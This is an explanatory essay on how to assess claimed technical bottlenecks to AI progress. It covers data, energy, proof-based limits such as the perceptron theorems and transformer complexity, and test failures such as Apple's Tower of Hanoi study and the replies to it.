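# How to assess claimed technical bottlenecks to rapid progress in AI capabilities

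## What does a claim of a bottleneck say?

The capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, meaning the tasks they can carry out, have grown fast since the early 2010s, and forecasters disagree about whether that will continue. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would stall, slow down, keep its pace or accelerate. People who expect a slowdown usually have a particular obstacle in mind, such as the internet running out of fresh text, utilities building power stations too slowly, or current models lacking some ability that more training cannot give them. A claim that an obstacle of this kind will slow progress is a claim of a technical bottleneck.

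Some technologies do hit bottlenecks. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots. Computer chips, however, doubled in power about every two years for five decades. So a claim of a bottleneck is worth examining before accepting or dismissing it, and that starts with knowing what goes into making AI better.

### The inputs to AI progress

Developers use four inputs to improve AI capabilities. Compute is the computing power they use to train and run models and to test research ideas. Data is the text, images and other material that models learn from. Algorithms are the methods for training and running models, and a better algorithm gets the same result with less compute. Research labour is the work of finding better algorithms, which people do with growing help from AI.

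In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute" by multiplying three trends. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on compute grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. If spending stayed flat, the other two trends would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, which is much slower but far from a halt. However, algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Flat spending could therefore slow algorithmic progress too, and growth could fall below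 4.5-fold.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers track its progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls most other techniques ways of harnessing the intelligence produced by pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, developers reward the model for successful answers or actions. This can make a model much more capable. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A shortage that affects only pretraining therefore need not limit every source of capability gains.

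Much of the confidence that more inputs will bring better models rests on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how loss falls as compute, data and model size grow. According to Bengio and colleagues, the pattern has held while models grew by six orders of magnitude, but it is an observed regularity with no mathematical guarantee. It could fail at scales nobody has tried, though anyone who predicts that it will still has to give a reason.

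### Bottlenecks and their lookalikes

A bottleneck is a scarce input or missing ability that limits overall progress even when everything else improves. A friction slows progress or makes it more expensive without stopping it. For example, the growing difficulty of chip research has been a friction, because firms hired more researchers and chips kept improving. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

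Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence, along with what might counter each one. They decline to say which are fundamental limits that would cause a plateau of several years and which are "mere frictions".

| Obstacle | How it could limit progress | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | High-quality data stops growing fast enough | Model-made data, simulations, learning by interaction, methods that need less data |
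| Resource demand | Money, chips, energy and sites cannot keep up | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, large-scale construction |
| Insufficient paradigm | Large pretrained neural networks cannot reach human-level AI, whatever developers add to them | Extensions of the method, or a new one |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort and larger experiments | AI systems that make research more efficient |
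| Abstraction barrier | Models trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data | Many systems working together, learning by interaction |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can score general abilities above human level quickly enough | AI-built tests, AI help for human graders |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public backlash lead to limits on development | Competition between firms and between states |

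The bottleneck in the last row is political, and the others are technical. The third column lists a workaround for every bottleneck, but listing a workaround is much easier than making it work.

Slow adoption is different from slow progress in capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs three to five more years for regulatory approval, integration and physician training. *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, gives the example of drug discovery. AI may find promising compounds far faster, but clinical trials still have to recruit and monitor human patients. Such delays limit how much AI helps patients, but they don't limit what the next model can do unless disappointing sales lead investors to stop funding larger training runs. Anyone who claims that slow adoption will slow progress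 in this way should state that the bottleneck is funding.

People also mistake present weaknesses for bottlenecks. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* listed tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do, including carrying out multi-day projects independently and solving mathematical problems that need novel insight. Later that year, Genewein and colleagues cited an AI-made proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and an AI run that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Weaknesses can disappear abruptly because labs work to fix them. One Useful Thing borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds a whole system back and so attracts everybody's effort. But some weaknesses persist, and the same essay notes that models' inability to remember new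 tasks permanently had barely improved.

A weakness can also show that AI has far to go without showing that progress is slowing. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, compared AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, very fast but a long way from the other side. Someone who says that models cannot yet do something is describing how far AI has to go. To claim a bottleneck, they must also say that the weakness will last and that other progress depends on fixing it.

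### The four premises

Any claim of a bottleneck concerns some input or ability, call it X, and some stretch of years. It needs four premises:

1. Progress depends on X.
2. X will fall short.
3. No workaround will arrive in the period.
4. The shortfall is large enough to slow progress overall.

The conclusion depends on every premise, so a critic only has to refute one. For the abstraction barrier in the table, Genewein and colleagues suggest that large groups of human-level systems might push collective ability well past the human level, even if no single system could form new concepts. If so, overall progress would not depend on fixing that weakness, and the first premise would be false.

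Electricity is a case where critics deny the second premise. Bengio and colleagues collected estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will need between 4 and 16 gigawatts, and that the construction under way in the United States is probably enough for runs of about 10 gigawatts. They conclude that energy will probably not stop the growth of compute this decade. These estimates are a good reason to doubt an energy bottleneck, but they don't refute it, because the largest runs could need well over 10 gigawatts.

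The dispute over data is mostly about the third premise. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Work in creative writing or strategic planning is harder to check, and errors may accumulate from one generation of models to the next. A workaround in one domain may therefore not relieve the shortage in another.

The fourth premise can be checked against past trends. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compared trends on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, driven by models trained to reason at length. Any scarcity in those years was not large enough to slow progress on those three measures.

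X has to mean the same thing throughout. In the first premise, "data" often means everything a model can learn from, and progress surely depends on data in that sense. In the second premise, it means only human-written text on the public internet, which is finite. No single meaning makes both premises true, though each sounds true with the meaning it uses.

### What kind of support the claim has

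Some claims of a bottleneck come with a proof, but the proof may apply only to a particular design. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what such a program can prove. A program that tries changes out and keeps the ones that work doesn't face this limit, because it doesn't need a proof before making a change.

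Other claims of a bottleneck rest on a test that an AI system failed. For instance, researchers have found that a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an AI agent's whole task. Such a result shows what the system lacked when it was tested, but it takes a separate argument to show that later models will lack it too.

A third group of claims relies on a resource forecast, which compares expected demand with estimated supply and gives a date when demand will exceed supply. Such a forecast supports the second premise but usually little else.

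Finally, some models describe how inputs combine. Cunningham and colleagues name human labour, data and three uses of compute (training, experiments and running models) as possible bottlenecks. In their model, whether one of these is a bottleneck depends on how well the other inputs can substitute for it. Such a model directly addresses the first and fourth premises.

The third premise, that no workaround will arrive, gets the least support from these kinds of evidence. A proof excludes workarounds only within the methods it covers, and a model of inputs covers only the substitutes its makers included. Yet the premise is sweeping, because it requires every possible workaround to fail. If four independent approaches each had a 30% chance of success, the chance that all four fail would be 24%.

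### Multiplying the premises

Suppose someone gives each of the four premises an 80% chance. If the premises are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A person can therefore find every premise likely and still have reason to bet against the conclusion. For the combined chance to reach 50%, each premise would need a probability of about 84%.

However, the premises are rarely independent, and this matters more than the exact percentages. If four statements each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true can be anywhere from 20% (if no two ever fail together) to 80% (if they always fail together). Some dependencies between the premises raise this chance. If labs with billions to spend cannot find enough of X, that is a sign that X is also hard to replace, and a shortage that labs cannot work around is more likely to slow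 progress. Other dependencies lower the chance. The more progress depends on X, the harder labs will work to get around it.

The probability that all the premises come true is the product of each one's probability given that the earlier ones have come true. If those probabilities are 80%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the product is 55%. If a shortage mainly prompts people to look for workarounds, the probabilities might be 80%, 80%, 60% and 80%, and the product 31%.

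People find this sort of imagining hard, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy. In a passage that the blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes, he suggests that the forecaster Nate Silver made this error when estimating Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. He thinks Silver probably judged the later stages by his original view of Trump, when he should have asked what he would believe about a Trump who had already won all the earlier ones. In the entry *multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky adds that people who are reluctant to assign high probabilities to single steps can lower the apparent probability of the whole. Someone eager to dismiss a bottleneck could split the four premises into eight, give each 80% and treat them as independent, and the product would drop to 17% although nothing about the world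 has changed.

Even if each bottleneck is unlikely to slow progress, there can be a much higher chance that at least one will. If each of the six technical obstacles in the table had an independent 10% chance of slowing progress, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 47%.

### Turning a slogan into a testable claim

Data came up as a limiting factor in five of the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One participant said that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". As a forecast, this lacks an amount and a date, though it is a reasonable remark in conversation. The popular version, "AI is running out of data", lacks them too.

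Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, supply much of what is missing. They forecast that, if trends continue, training datasets will be about as large as the whole stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. That gives a quantity, a threshold and a range of dates. It remains a forecast about text, and the paper itself names model-made data, learning from other domains and more efficient use of data as ways in which progress might continue. To get a claim about AI progress, one has to add a mechanism and say what would count against it. One version, with illustrative dates and cut-offs, might run:

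> By the end of 2028, the largest pretraining runs will have used at least 90% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text on the public internet. Repeating that text or adding model-written text will improve a model much less than fresh human text does. Pretraining loss at the leading labs will therefore fall less than half as fast in 2029 and 2030 as it did from 2022 through 2025, and a broad index of capabilities will rise less than half as fast as it did then.

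The claim can fail in several ways. If the runs leave much of the text unused, the second premise was false. If they use it up and loss keeps falling at the old pace, either the supposed mechanism is wrong or someone has found a workaround. If loss falls more slowly but the capability index keeps rising at its old pace, reinforcement learning or something else is making up for the slowdown in pretraining, and the claim about overall progress is false.

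The claim includes a comparison with 2022–2025 because "slower" could mean slower than before or slower than progress would have been with unlimited data, and anyone can look up the past rate but not the hypothetical one.

Measurements of the right kind already exist. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to figures that OpenAI had published for its own models. The logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If someone had predicted that a data shortage would slow pretraining in 2026, these figures would count heavily against the prediction. However, they come from one company and a test set of its own code. Model-generated data is relatively easy to check in code, so there could still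 be a shortage of good prose. The figures also don't contradict the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, because datasets can reach the size of the text supply while models improve faster than ever.

No figures could disprove the slogan that AI is running out of data. If models stop improving, someone who believes it can say the data has run out. If they improve more slowly, the believer can say it is starting to run out. If labs keep up the pace by training on model-generated text, that can be taken as proof that the human text was gone, and if progress speeds up, the limit can be said to be still ahead. Because the slogan fits all these outcomes, it doesn't help anyone predict what will happen in 2029.

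## Does a mathematical proof of a limit show that progress must slow?

A correct proof that AI systems cannot do something applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. No amount of money or ingenuity will produce a counterexample among those systems, but the proof can still be weaker support for a bottleneck than it looks, because developers can build systems that don't meet the assumptions. They did so early in the history of neural networks.

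### The perceptron theorems

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied the perceptron, a simple kind of neural network that makes yes-or-no decisions. It has a set of detectors, each of which outputs 1 or 0 based on part of the input. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights but not the detectors.

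The standard small example of what such a device cannot do is "exclusive or", or XOR. There are two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is yes if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose each detector reads a single input. Call the weights u and v, and the threshold t. The perceptron then has to meet four conditions:

| a | b | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 ≤ t |
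| 1 | 0 | yes | u > t |
| 0 | 1 | yes | v > t |
| 1 | 1 | no | u + v ≤ t |

The two middle conditions together give u + v > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so u + v > t, which contradicts the last row. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so more training cannot help.

Adding a second layer solves the problem in all four cases. One unit outputs 1 when a + b exceeds 0.5, and another outputs 1 when a + b exceeds 1.5. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs yes if the difference exceeds 0.5.

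Minsky and Papert used the same pattern to prove a less obvious result, that a perceptron can't determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each of its detectors covers only a small patch of the picture. Some long figures in two pieces become connected if either the left end or the right end is changed in a certain way, but are still in two pieces if both changes are made. No detector covers both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the perceptron's total, whether or not the other change is made. If each amount alone is enough to push the total over the threshold, both together push it further over, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as connected.

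The restriction to small patches is essential, because a detector that covered the whole picture might do the entire job by itself. As Minsky and Papert put it, "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory". But they showed that relaxing the restriction a little would not help much, because on a 100 by 100 grid each detector would need to cover many hundreds of points.

Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem for networks with several layers. They offered an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to several layers would be sterile, and called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. Many readers took their book as a proof against neural networks in general. Research funding for neural networks then declined for about 15 years. The decline had several causes, but the university course text *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* describes the book as a focal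 point for the scepticism. In *One AI or Many?*, on the site Daily Papert, Papert later retold the episode as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are the huntsman sent to kill Snow White, who survives.

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to an error. Every leading language model is now a network with dozens of layers. The 1969 theorems are still true of the perceptrons they describe, but they showed only that one design lacked an ability. The case for a bottleneck also depended on a hunch that no other design would supply that ability.

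### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues mathematically that language models that write one token after another are "doomed". He repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, as PPC Land reported in *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. He lets e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. In his original posts, which the notes site Scrapbox reproduces, LeCun said that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem.

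The algebra is right. With e = 0.01, the chance of success is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, takes the open question to be whether real systems fit those assumptions, particularly systems that can check their work. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

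Recovery changes the numbers a great deal. If the model catches and repairs 99% of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000:

| Steps | Success with no repair | Success if the model repairs 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 37% |

The decline is still exponential, but it sets in at tasks 100 times as long. Better repair would push it out further.

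Reliable checks along the way can remove the exponential altogether. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a 1% error rate per step, and a test only at the end. A model that starts again after every failure would need about 23,000 attempts on average, or some 23 million steps. If there is instead a test after every 100 steps, and the model redoes only the block that failed, each block takes 2.7 attempts on average and the whole task takes about 2,700 steps. Doubling the length of the task then roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

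The assumption that errors are independent also matters, even if the model never corrects its errors. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine tasks out of ten and errs on 10% of the steps in the remaining one. Its average error rate is 1% per step. It completes 90% of 100-step tasks, but the formula gives 37%.

AI systems now complete some tasks that would be hopeless according to the formula. For example, Genewein and colleagues cite an AI translation of a 500,000-line program. If each line had a 1% chance of a fatal error and the system repaired 99% of those errors, the chance of completing the translation would be less than one in a billion billion. So either the system was far better than that at repairing errors, or most of the errors it left weren't fatal, as is common in software.

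A formal proof leaves less room for error, because a single invalid step spoils it. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made proof about matrix multiplication, written for Lean, a program that checks every inference. Go Check Yourself rebuilt all 592 of its modules and ran them through two separate checkers without an error (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

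These are successes that companies chose to publish, so they don't show how often systems succeed. They also come from fields where compilers, tests and proof checkers find mistakes easily. LeCun's formula may describe the difficulty much better in work that nobody can check until the end, such as a long-term business plan. His argument is a good reason to ask how often a system notices its own mistakes, but not to expect every long task to fail.

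### What a transformer can compute

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers to produce the next token. Each layer works on all positions of the text at once. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations a transformer can perform one after another before it outputs the next token.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a formal version of this observation in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They assumed that the precision of a transformer's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Such a transformer, answering in a single pass, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve using a polynomial number of threshold gates, each of which takes a weighted vote, as a perceptron does.

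One problem that might lie outside the class is finding the final order of five cups from a list of n shuffles. The obvious method updates the order n times in sequence. If TC⁰ is smaller than another class called NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly in one pass for every n.

When *Perceptrons* came out, nobody had proved that TC⁰ is smaller, and the problem remains unsolved. It is hard to prove that even two layers of threshold gates are too weak to solve a given problem. Some problems are provably beyond a two-layer network of polynomial size if its weights are small and there is a clear gap between its yes and no outputs. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) calls proving strong lower bounds for two layers with weights of any size "a major open problem in circuit complexity".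 The claim that transformers cannot track the cups in one pass therefore rests partly on theorems and partly on conjecture.

A language model also doesn't have to answer in one pass. It can write down the order of the cups after the first shuffle, read that line back, write the order after the second, and so on, so each line requires only one update. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved, under some technical assumptions, that transformers can solve problems like the cups by writing a number of steps proportional to the input's length. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

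Guhao Feng and colleagues reached a similar result for arithmetic and linear equations in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a transformer of fixed depth that must answer directly would have to grow faster than any polynomial as the problems get longer. But a transformer of constant size can solve them if it writes out the derivation.

A very short written chain adds little. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that chains whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length stay within TC⁰. With an alphabet of two symbols and an input of 1,024 symbols, a chain of 10 symbols has 1,024 possible versions, few enough for a circuit to test them all in parallel. A chain as long as the input would have 2¹⁰²⁴ versions, too many to test this way. The argument shows why the length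 of the chain matters, but it doesn't settle how much power longer chains have.

The one-pass limit can also have little effect in practice, because the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length. A network could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which would take 10 rounds for about 1,000 shuffles and 20 for about a million. A network with dozens of layers might therefore handle every list of shuffles that anyone would give it.

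None of this guarantees that training will find a network that does these things. Minsky and Papert made the same complaint about a theorem in the perceptron's favour. The theorem guaranteed that training would eventually find the right weights if any existed, but trying every possible setting would also find them, and the useful question was how long training would take. A proof that a transformer can do something also leaves that question open.

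Developers did, however, make the written steps useful. The models trained to reason at length, which Epoch AI credits with the recent acceleration, write out many steps before they answer. This takes extra compute, so the one-pass limit has made progress harder without stopping it. Anyone who had read the theorem as a limit on what language models could ever do would have missed this workaround.

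### Proved limits and believed ones

Some limits that experts treat as settled have never been proved. Integer multiplication supplied one example. The method taught at school needs about n² single-digit multiplications for two n-digit numbers, and leading mathematicians thought no method could do fundamentally better until Anatoly Karatsuba found one in 1960. Scientific American illustrates his method with 12 × 34. The school method takes four products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's takes three: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 leaves 10, the sum of the two missing products. The 3 is in hundreds, the 10 in tens and the 8 in ones, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408.

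By 1971, later methods had reduced the number of steps to about n log n log log n. Computer scientists found that formula "disturbingly inelegant", according to Communications of the ACM, and many expected the true minimum to be n log n. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n with an algorithm published in 2021, and most people expected no further improvement.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made algorithm that multiplies integers in about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, for a tiny positive ε, which is slightly fewer than n log n. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) recalled that n log n was "widely believed to be optimal". He wrote that, unlike this result, most of the others in the release had at least been thought true.

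There has been no practical effect so far. In the first version ε was 2⁻¹⁸², which for numbers a trillion bits long would save less than one part in 10⁵⁴ even without any overhead. In *What AI math is like*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (writing as vitalik.eth, 2026) calls most of the recent algorithms "galactic", meaning that their fixed overhead is too large for them to be worth using at any practical size. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use, though he expected the ideas to find some in time. So practical progress need not change pace when a limit is proved or when a believed limit turns out to be false.

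AI systems settled several other long-standing conjectures about computation that autumn:

| Conjecture | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Multiplying n-bit integers takes at least about n log n steps | False |
| A basic type of logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve (the Exponential Time Hypothesis) | False |
| Some method multiplies n × n matrices in about n² steps | False, the true figure is about n^2.25 |
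| Random choices save no memory in computations that use very little of it (L = BPL) | True |
| The permanent, a relative of the determinant, has no algebraic circuits of polynomial size (VP ≠ VNP) | True |

The second result appears in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Aaronson (2026) explains the last in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to derive many other limits, each of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem takes at least a certain amount of time". Those results lost their support in a day, although their reasoning was sound.

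Experts' beliefs had some value, since two of the five held. The mistakes included optimism as well as pessimism. Many researchers had been sure that matrix multiplication could approach n² steps, but no algorithm that fast exists. Aaronson recalled in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had been sceptical because he had never seen a strong argument for the belief. Decades without a better algorithm are some evidence that none exists, but they are weaker evidence once a much more capable searcher starts looking.

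In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote that every computer scientist "knows" that solving n linear equations takes about n³ multiplications, though nobody could begin to prove it. Volker Strassen disproved this belief the year the book came out, by publishing a method that needs only about n^2.81.

### What a proof would need

To establish a bottleneck, a proof would have to cover every system that developers could switch to, including deeper networks, systems that write out their steps or call other software, and designs nobody has thought of yet. It could not depend on an unproved conjecture. It would also have to apply at sizes that matter in practice, and to something that overall progress depends on. Theorems about particular networks usually don't cover enough of the alternatives. Arguments from the physics of computation cover more, but the limits they set are usually far beyond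 what present hardware can reach.

The new result on matrix multiplication is a serious candidate for such a proof, because most of the arithmetic in neural networks is matrix multiplication. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the result ends the old hope of multiplying matrices almost as fast as one can write down their entries. The bound applies to every algebraic method, including those nobody has invented yet.

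But AI chips are still far above this floor. To multiply matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, they mostly use the school method, which takes 10¹² multiplications. The floor is 10,000^2.25, or 10⁹, which is about 1,000 times fewer, ignoring constant factors. Those constants may well keep engineers from ever getting near the floor, but then the obstacle is the amount of computation the known algorithms need, not the theorem. Developers can also buy more chips or design models that need fewer multiplications.

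One limit that does apply to every language model comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Pretraining loss is the average surprise at the next token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose that, given everything the model has read, four words are equally likely to come next. A model that gives each of them 25% has an average loss of 2 bits. If it gives one word 40% and the others 20% each, its loss is lower when that word comes up but higher otherwise, and the average rises to 2.07 bits. No other choice of probabilities brings the average below 2 bits. In general, a model's average loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text, which is how unpredictable the text would be to a perfect predictor with the same information.

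This holds for transformers and whatever replaces them, with any amount of data and compute. The loss on a given kind of text therefore cannot keep falling by equal amounts forever. However, nobody knows exactly how much of human text is unpredictable, so the theorem cannot be used to date the slowdown. Capabilities can also rise without a fall in pretraining loss, as they did between GPT-4o and o3. Anyone predicting slower progress in 2029 from Shannon's limit would have to estimate the lowest possible loss, show that the leading models will be close to it by then, and explain why reinforcement learning could not compensate.

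## Does failure on a test reveal a lasting limit?

Proofs seldom cover every system that developers might build, so most claims that AI lacks some ability rest on tests. A failed test may have involved only one model, one prompt, one set of tools and settings, and one way of scoring the answers. If any of these caused the failure, changing it may fix the problem.

### Other reasons for a low score

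| Possible cause | How it leads to failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated model | A newer model may already succeed | Repeat the test on the best current model |
| Poor prompt | The instructions are vague or ask for the wrong thing | Have someone who gets good results from the model rewrite them |
| No tools | The model must do by hand what software could do | Allow the tools a person would use for the job |
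| Output cap | A full answer is longer than the model may write | Work out the length of a correct answer, and see whether the first mistake comes before the cap |
| Faulty task | The task has no solution or leaves out necessary information | Have a person or a program solve every item |
| Wrong scoring rule | The scorer rejects good answers | Score an answer known to be correct, and read some of the rejected ones |

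A model's test score can depend heavily on how the model is run, so a low score may badly understate what it can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running a later model. In the standard setup, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software condensed long conversations. With reasoning effort set to low, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98% in the other.

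Smaller losses can also add up. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) give the example of nine settings that each reduce a model's performance by 10%. If the losses are independent, the model shows only 39% of what it can do. Real losses are not independent, since a good setting can make up for a bad one, but the example shows how a test with no serious flaw can still give a misleading result.

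The use of outdated models is the easiest problem to measure. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. They measured how far each paper's best model was behind the best one available at the time of the test, using an index that combines many capability tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, they had to estimate most of the test dates, and the median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% of the full texts reported whether it was on.

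Models are also often superseded before researchers publish their results. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 model evaluations. Of those published in 2026 on a model with an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor did. Among journal articles published after a successor's release, about four in five were also submitted after it, so faster peer review would not have helped much. In medicine, the most rigorous studies tend to test the oldest models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint.

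None of these studies repeated the old tests on new models, so nobody knows what share of "AI cannot" findings were false by the time they appeared. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that a finding based on an older model is not necessarily wrong. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and could not confirm that they did. An old model is a reason to repeat the test, which a newer model might pass or fail.

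### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which reported a negative result that attracted far more attention than most. They tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used puzzles because they could increase the difficulty gradually and have a program check every move.

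The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, and the player must move it to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

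Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost every time. On the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

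Critics of language models welcomed the failure. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "truly embarrassing" that the models could not reliably solve a puzzle whose solution is all over the web.

The best-known reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which the AI model Claude Opus largely wrote, made three main objections:

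1. Long solutions don't fit. At about ten tokens a move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000.
2. Some River Crossing puzzles have no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can get everyone across, yet the scorer counted these puzzles as failures.
3. The models did very well when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks.

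The second objection is correct, and trying to solve each puzzle with a program would have revealed the impossible ones before publication. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles in a revised version and pointed out that the models mostly failed on puzzles with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

The first objection, that the models ran out of room, is correct for 13 disks or more, and the revised paper dropped those puzzles too. But it can't explain a failure at eight disks, where the solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. With eight disks, the models typically made an illegal move around move 40, long before they could have run out of room.

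Lawsen's first version seemed to explain the eight-disk failures as well. It assumed that models had to write out the full list of moves again at every step, which would exhaust the 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. After commenters pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen corrected the assumption and a mistake in the number of tokens per move. He argued instead that models choose to stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. Some outputs contained this explanation. Stopping early may explain some of the unfinished answers, but not illegal moves near the start.

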